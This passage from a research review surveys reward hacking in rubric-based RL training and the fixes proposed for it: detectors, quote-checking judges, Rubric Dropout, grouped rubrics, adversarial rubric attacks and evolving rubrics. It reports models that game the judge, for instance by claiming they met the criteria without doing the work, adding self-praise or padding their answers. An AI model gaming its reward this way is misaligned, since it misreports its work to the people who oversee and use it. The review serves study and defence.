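The detector flagged exploitation in all six affected runs. With Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual format run. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was off by 33 steps with the same Qwen model and by 45 with Claude Sonnet. A simpler monitor that read answers from 16 fixed points in training missed three of the six runs. The detector cost about 5 cents per run.

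The detector was less reliable at naming the shortcut. For example, it described the "feel free" habit as length inflation, although it cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on that label might penalize length and leave the habit in place. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. The detector also read each log after training had finished, so its use as an early warning is untested.

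### Claims of compliance without a planted bias

*OPD Before RL*, an October 2026 paper by a different team (Wang, Shi and colleagues), found models praising their own answers without any planted bonus. It compared two ways to prepare small models for rubric training. In the first, the small model imitates complete answers by a larger model that can see the rubric. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Both versions then train on rubric scores from the judge, Qwen3-32B.

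On science questions from RubricHub, the model that had imitated complete answers increasingly described good answers instead of writing them. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states. The model's answer stated that it had presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, while the distilled model's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

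After 600 steps of rubric training, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the distilled model's. The researchers think the habit may come from the larger model, which was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric.

When the researchers instead asked the larger model just to write a complete answer, a different trick appeared. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the small model wrote instructions, such as to provide a quantitative example, without providing one, and scored 30 out of 30. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias shifts training pressure towards other biases.

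### Making the judge quote its evidence

Wang, Shi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers to see how much of the score was undeserved. They told the model not to give credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance, and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A separate check removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for content without supplying it. They then recalculated the score with the original weights.

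| Scoring of the same 4,096 answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading by the judge | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The judge's second reading caused nearly all of the drop, and the quotation check removed only another 0.018. But the demand for quotations and the warning about empty claims were part of the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which one affected the second reading.

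The distilled model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weaker evidence of honest answers than it looks, because the researchers regraded only the 1.7% of answers that were flagged, so the average could hardly have fallen by more than 0.017. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini applied similar strict instructions to every answer. The distilled models still scored higher on science, but by much smaller margins (0.735 to 0.682 for the 3B model and 0.829 to 0.815 for the 7B model).

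A deletion test in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives more direct evidence that judges credit missing content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion, deleting everything the criterion asked for and leaving the generic statements. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had credited in the full answers, it still credited 82.0% after the deletion. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, GPT-4o-mini still credited 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content instead of generic statements thus lowered the share by only 11.1 percentage points.

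Fan and Yoon's training method scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, then limits the credit to the lowest of the three scores. Removing the evidence checks lowered results by 1.2 points on difficult HealthBench questions and by 2.6 points on a dental X-ray benchmark. Each version was trained once.

Quotations are a limited safeguard because a quoted sentence can be real and still be wrong, or cover only part of a compound criterion, and a judge cannot quote the absence of an error. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) therefore sets different rules of evidence for different kinds of criteria. The judge may also misquote a good answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, recommends treating a failed quotation check as a system error, never as a reason to deduct points.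 That seems fairer than removing the credit, at least when the judge has only miscopied a sentence.

### When every answer gets full marks

By step 600 of the run with false claims, all eight answers to the prompt received full credit in 41.2% of groups. The rubric scores in those groups gave GRPO no signal to learn from, although a length penalty could still separate the answers. Because empty claims already received credit, replacing one with a real derivation earned no additional rubric reward.

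Scores can reach this ceiling in other ways. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 32,653 groups of answers during training. In 24.5% of the groups, all the answers got the same score, and in 95.5% of those, that score was at least 0.8. They conclude that the model had learned to satisfy the whole rubric. However, their judge was a 1.7B model, and the scores alone don't show whether the answers were good or had fooled it. A developer would need to regrade a sample before deciding whether to write harder criteria or find a better judge.

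### AdvancedIF's two extra criteria

Researchers at Meta had reported false claims of compliance in 2025. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and noticed that it had begun adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, paraphrased here:

- The response is clean, without odd additions such as a long self-evaluation.
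- The response is complete, and its last sentence isn't cut off.

In one example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the extra criteria, the model writes five jokes and stops. Without them, it follows each joke with a note on which requirements the joke meets, then repeatedly revises and reprints the set.

These criteria have a large effect because He and colleagues use all-or-nothing scoring, so an answer can lose its whole reward for one boastful paragraph. If the reward were the average of nine equally weighted criteria, the answer would lose only a ninth of the maximum reward, and the paragraph would still raise its reward overall if it misled the judge into passing the answer on two other criteria.

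The team also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 from 0.515 to 0.728. They report that the extra criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than the rate of such remarks before and after. The criteria also cover only tricks the researchers had already noticed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead uses a model to look for flaws that are more common in high-scoring answers, such as padding and formulaic openings, and turn them into negative criteria.

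### When formatting and length deserve credit

Formatting, unlike self-praise, can be useful to a reader. One rubric in AdvancedIF checks that the name of each hiking trail is bold, italic and underlined, because the user asked for that. CHERRL's format bonus, by contrast, rewards a set structure whether or not it suits the task. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, counts formatting, keywords or length as gaming only when they raise the score without improving the substance. Similarly, the strict grading instructions in *OPD Before RL* tell the judge not to penalize headings, summaries or completed derivations, and not to discount real evidence because of a boastful sentence elsewhere in the answer.

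Length is harder to classify, because a longer answer often does contain more. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, answers ranked 1.3 places higher with each doubling in length, even among answers to the same question. Some of that rise could be deserved. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) separates deserved preference from bias by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Several judges preferred the padded answers, which is a true length bias, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All five judges could also recognize when a longer answer was more complete, so a flat penalty on length would discard some good judgments along with the bad ones. The grading instructions for school essays in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) are more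 precise, since extra text earns a higher score only if it supplies more of the evidence the rubric requires.

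## Rubric Dropout and other repairs to rubric rewards

Better judging can't make up for missing criteria, so researchers have also tried to make the reward harder to exploit. They have changed which criteria count at each training step, how verdicts become a score, and what the rubric contains before and during training.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

If a rubric always gives credit for a closing summary, a model can learn to put one in every answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that credit less reliable. At each training step, a program ignores a random share of the criteria, 30% or 50% in most of the paper's tests, and calculates the weighted score from the rest. It always keeps at least three criteria.

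Here is an invented rubric of six equally weighted criteria for a question about a child's fever, with three answers.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose for the child's weight | met | unmet | unmet |
| Says how often to repeat the dose | met | unmet | unmet |
| Lists the signs that need urgent care | met | unmet | unmet |
| Uses plain language | met | met | met |
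| Has clear headings | unmet | unmet | unmet |
| Ends with a summary | unmet | met | unmet |

If each step keeps three of the six criteria, there are 20 possible subsets. B beats C only when the subset includes the summary criterion, which happens in 10 of the 20. A beats C in 19 of them, because only one subset leaves out all three of the criteria on which A is better.

B still earns more than C on average, because an answer's average score over all the subsets equals its score on the full rubric. Dropout only makes the reward for the summary vary more. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows learning a single trick more than it slows broad improvement, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

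All the attempts at a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose the model wrote answer A twice. If the program scored one copy on the first three criteria and the other on the dose, headings and summary, the copies would get 1.0 and 0.33. Training would then encourage one answer and discourage an identical one. The program draws a new subset only at the next step.

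Many rubrics state the same requirement in several ways, which weakens Rubric Dropout. If three criteria all require clear structure and the program drops each independently with probability one half, it removes all three only an eighth of the time. The Block Dropout variant groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it removes the whole requirement half the time.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to HealthBench Hard and to 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark. The table shows the results for the 8B model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

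| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The model trained without dropout was much better at its peak than the dropout models were later in training, so a developer who can afford occasional checks by a stronger judge would gain more from stopping early than from dropout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but these checks cover only a small fraction of the training answers.

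The medical gain may be due to chance. The researchers trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. In the late period, the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the model without dropout averaged 23.2. The 3.1-point difference between the two identical set-ups is larger than the two-point gain in the table. The same repeats weaken the case for Block Dropout, which beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in one pair of runs and lost by 1.1 in the other. However, it scored higher in the other five combinations of field and model size, by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

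On the training prompts, scores on the full rubric stayed about the same with and without dropout, at 95% to 98%. The training judge gave these scores, and by then it was giving too much credit. The scores therefore show that dropout didn't slow the optimization, but not that the answers were good. The science test isn't far from the training data, because RubricHub built its science prompts from ResearchQA.

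Dropout adds almost no computation, because the judge grades every criterion anyway and the program just leaves some verdicts out of the reward. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replaces the weighted sum with protocol-level rubrics so that easy criteria can't make up for a missed key point. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

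The two rules can rank answers differently. Here is an invented rubric for a user who writes that their baby has a fever:

| Group | Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Asks how old the baby is | 3 | met | met |
| Urgency | Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 3 | met | unmet |
| Home care | Explains how to take a temperature | 1 | unmet | met |
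| Home care | Recommends fluids | 1 | unmet | met |
| Home care | Recommends light clothing | 1 | unmet | met |
| Home care | Says when to check again | 1 | unmet | met |

The weighted sum gives A 6/10 and B 7/10. With groups, A still scores 6/10, but B gets nothing for urgency and drops to 4/10.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with different versions of the reward. They graded the models on HealthBench's question-specific criteria and on the physician-consensus criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. Scores for the trained models are averages of three runs.

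| Training reward | Question-specific | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating from the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The protocol-level rubric beats the weighted sum on both measures. But asking the judge for one overall rating works equally well, as it did in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and needs no grouping. In science, the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5 points on a similar measure, while grouping the original criteria and using an overall rating each recovered at most 3.2, so the rewritten wording matters more there.

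None of these rewards restored the untrained model's consensus score. They still add the groups' scores together, so a model can gain by writing material for another group. Answers from the protocol-level run averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's selected answers did much better, reaching 66.3 on the consensus criteria with about the same question-specific score. But it lowered scores elsewhere, including a 12-point drop for the 8B model on GPQA-Diamond.

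Failure clauses can cover flaws that the original rubric ignored. When the researchers edited 300 answers to recommend an unnecessary and risky medical test, the weighted-sum reward rose by 0.3 points, but the protocol-level reward fell by 5.8. Deleting an answer's most important recommendation lowered the protocol-level reward by only 2.2 points and the weighted-sum reward by 0.9, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit to lose.

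Grouping also creates the kind of criterion that BankerToolBench's reviewers reject, because the judge gives one verdict on a paragraph containing several requirements. Scale AI found that its judges' most common error was passing a compound criterion when only part of it was met. It might be safer to have the judge grade each criterion separately and have a program check that all of them are met.

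Doubao-mini was the judge during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge during evaluation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote the groups, but using another model to write them changed the consensus score by less than two points. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether the protocol-level training had helped. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%. The grouping happens once per prompt, but the researchers didn't measure how it affects the cost of judging during training.

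### Attacking a rubric before training

Neither dropout nor grouping adds criteria for facts missing from the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training begins. In their example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps for each prompt. In the attack, a model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the user. The attack succeeds only if the usual judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. In the repair, a model revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria remain. The process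 ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Rubrics written directly from the prompt scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for rubrics from the best existing method and 77.1% for those from RubricArmor.

Writing out the bad answers was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't have to be bad. The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria, and on one of the benchmarks the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

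The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and test score, though its lead was sometimes small. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, it raised Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate from 40.0% to 42.4%, while the best competing method reached 42.2%. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-3B, where RubricArmor reached 24.3% and the best competing method reached 22.8%.

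This is fairly weak evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers during training and GPT-4.1 judged the final models, so the judges may share weaknesses. The training tests also didn't track whether the judges' scores drifted apart, a check that Yang, Guo and colleagues did make. On HealthBench Hard, where physicians wrote the criteria independently, the trained models' average scores rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

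The attacker, the confirming judge and the repairer all run on the same language model, so the system may miss flaws that this model doesn't detect. It also finds only the tricks the attacker generates, and a model in training may find others. The repeated calls use most of the compute, although the system runs this process only once per prompt and stops early on more than half the prompts.

### Finding missing criteria during training

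*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version, either the untrained model or the one from the previous step. It lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric for that step.

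Rezaei and colleagues use a question about how to test for carbon dioxide to show how a fixed rubric can overlook something good in an answer. The rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky, so an answer gets no extra credit for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the added statement is false. Comparing answers can show how they differ without showing which is right.

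They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade new answers using only human-written criteria:

| Training reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus comparison with the untrained model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
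| Plus comparison with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The new criteria helped, but comparing two answers raised the rubric score hardly more than drawing criteria from one. Comparison did much better on the AlpacaEval win rate, though adjusting for length reduced its gain over the human-written rubric from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of the gain seems to come from longer answers. The method also takes more compute than the others so far, because every prompt needs extra answers and eight comparisons each time it comes up.

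### DR Tulu: a research agent with a changing rubric

All the tests above used single answers, but *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a changing rubric to an agent. The agent, also called DR Tulu, is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, opens pages, and writes a long answer with citations. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example runs, most of them by GPT-5, and then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 open-ended prompts.

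For most of these prompts, a model writes the starting rubric from the results of a web or paper search, which makes the criteria more specific. Without a search, 22% of criteria stated a fact that the answer should contain, and the rest named only a topic or a general quality. With a search, 56% stated such a fact. The starting criteria stay in use throughout training.

Each training step then works as follows:

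1. The agent makes several attempts at the prompt, using the real search tools.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all the attempts, including the pages the agent found, and proposes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria give credit for useful facts or strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalize flaws.
3. GPT-4.1-mini gives each final answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and GRPO updates the agent.
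4. The program deletes any added criterion on which all the attempts scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on one added criterion, score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on another, and all score 1 on a third. The standard deviations are 0.50, 0.22 and 0. The program deletes the third criterion, and if there is room for only one of the other two, it keeps the first.

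Like DRACO, which also rewrites its criteria during training, this method concentrates on whatever currently separates the agent's attempts. But a criterion can have a large spread without being valid. If a trick fools the judge in half the attempts, the criterion it exploits will rank near the top. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a related method that gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts, and it scored 1.2 points below the ordinary weighted sum. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason to check such criteria with a second judge.

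The method also can't correct a flaw that all the attempts share. If every answer repeats the same false claim, a criterion that penalizes the claim gives them all the same score, so the program deletes the criterion. The search-based starting criteria offer some protection because they don't depend on the agent's attempts.

Shao and colleagues give the clearest example of a new criterion reducing bad behavior, in a small side experiment without tools. They trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of AI systems that retrieve documents before answering. The starting rubric only rewarded mentioning the first paper on the method, and some answers turned into Python code. In a run where the rubric could change, GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric.

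The table shows the agent's scores on four benchmarks of long answers. ScholarQA covers scientific literature, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics.

| Stage of training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example runs | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 steps, Qwen3-8B writes and judges criteria | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
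| 1,000 steps, GPT-4.1 models write and judge | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Final model | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The final model performed about as well as OpenAI's Deep Research product at the time, which averaged 64.9. The model also improved on short factual questions with known answers, from an average of 58.0% to 61.3%, even though the rubric training used only long-form prompts. These short-answer scores are useful evidence because they don't come from a rubric.

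Most of the improvement probably came from training on rubrics in general. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, the changing rubric outperformed the search-based starting rubric alone by at most two points, averaged over three of the benchmarks. The lead grew over the 2,500 steps, which fits the idea that a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the agent improves.

Using search to write the fixed rubrics also helped modestly. After 500 steps, agents trained on rubrics written with search averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for those trained on rubrics written without it. Nearly all the gain over fine-tuning was on ScholarQA, and ResearchQA scores fell slightly.

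The agent doesn't need a judge stronger than itself at this stage. Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, wrote and judged the criteria almost as well as the GPT-4.1 models did over the first 1,000 steps. But both versions of the agent had already learned from GPT-5's example runs, so the training method still depended on a much stronger model.

The reward covers only the final answer, apart from smaller rewards for citations, format and making up to three searches. GPT-4.1 writes the criteria with the agent's searches in its input, but the judge grades without them. The method therefore doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

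The benchmarks have their own rubrics and use different judges from training, so they are a fairly independent test. Shao and colleagues found that the training runs with the highest rewards did not always score best on the benchmarks, and they suggest that some agents had learned the training judge's preferences. A changing rubric makes this harder to notice, because the same answer can get a different score from one step to the next. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on the 16 GPUs that the researchers normally used.

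### Judge errors or missing criteria?

The repairs target different weaknesses, and only DR Tulu has been through agent training.

| Repair | Trained an agent | Judge in training | Judge in evaluation | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | no | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | reliance on any one criterion |
| Protocol-level rubrics | no | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | trading key points for easy ones |
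| RubricArmor | no | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | missing and vague criteria |
| Online elicitation | no | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | missing criteria |
| DR Tulu | yes | GPT-4.1-mini | each benchmark's own | missing criteria |

None of these repairs makes the judge itself more accurate. Dropout can limit the damage from both judge errors and missing criteria without correcting either. RubricArmor should reduce some judge errors indirectly, because a criterion that states the expected facts leaves less for the judge to work out. A negative criterion in DR Tulu can also cancel the benefit of a trick that fools the judge, if GPT-4.1 detects the trick.

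Dropout should be the easiest repair to transfer to agents, since it reuses verdicts the judge has already given. Grouping could be harder to transfer when tasks are difficult. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treated a whole rubric as one all-or-nothing group, about two-thirds of the groups of attempts had identical rewards. Stricter rules could therefore leave weak agents, like those in the BankerToolBench training test, with even less to learn from.
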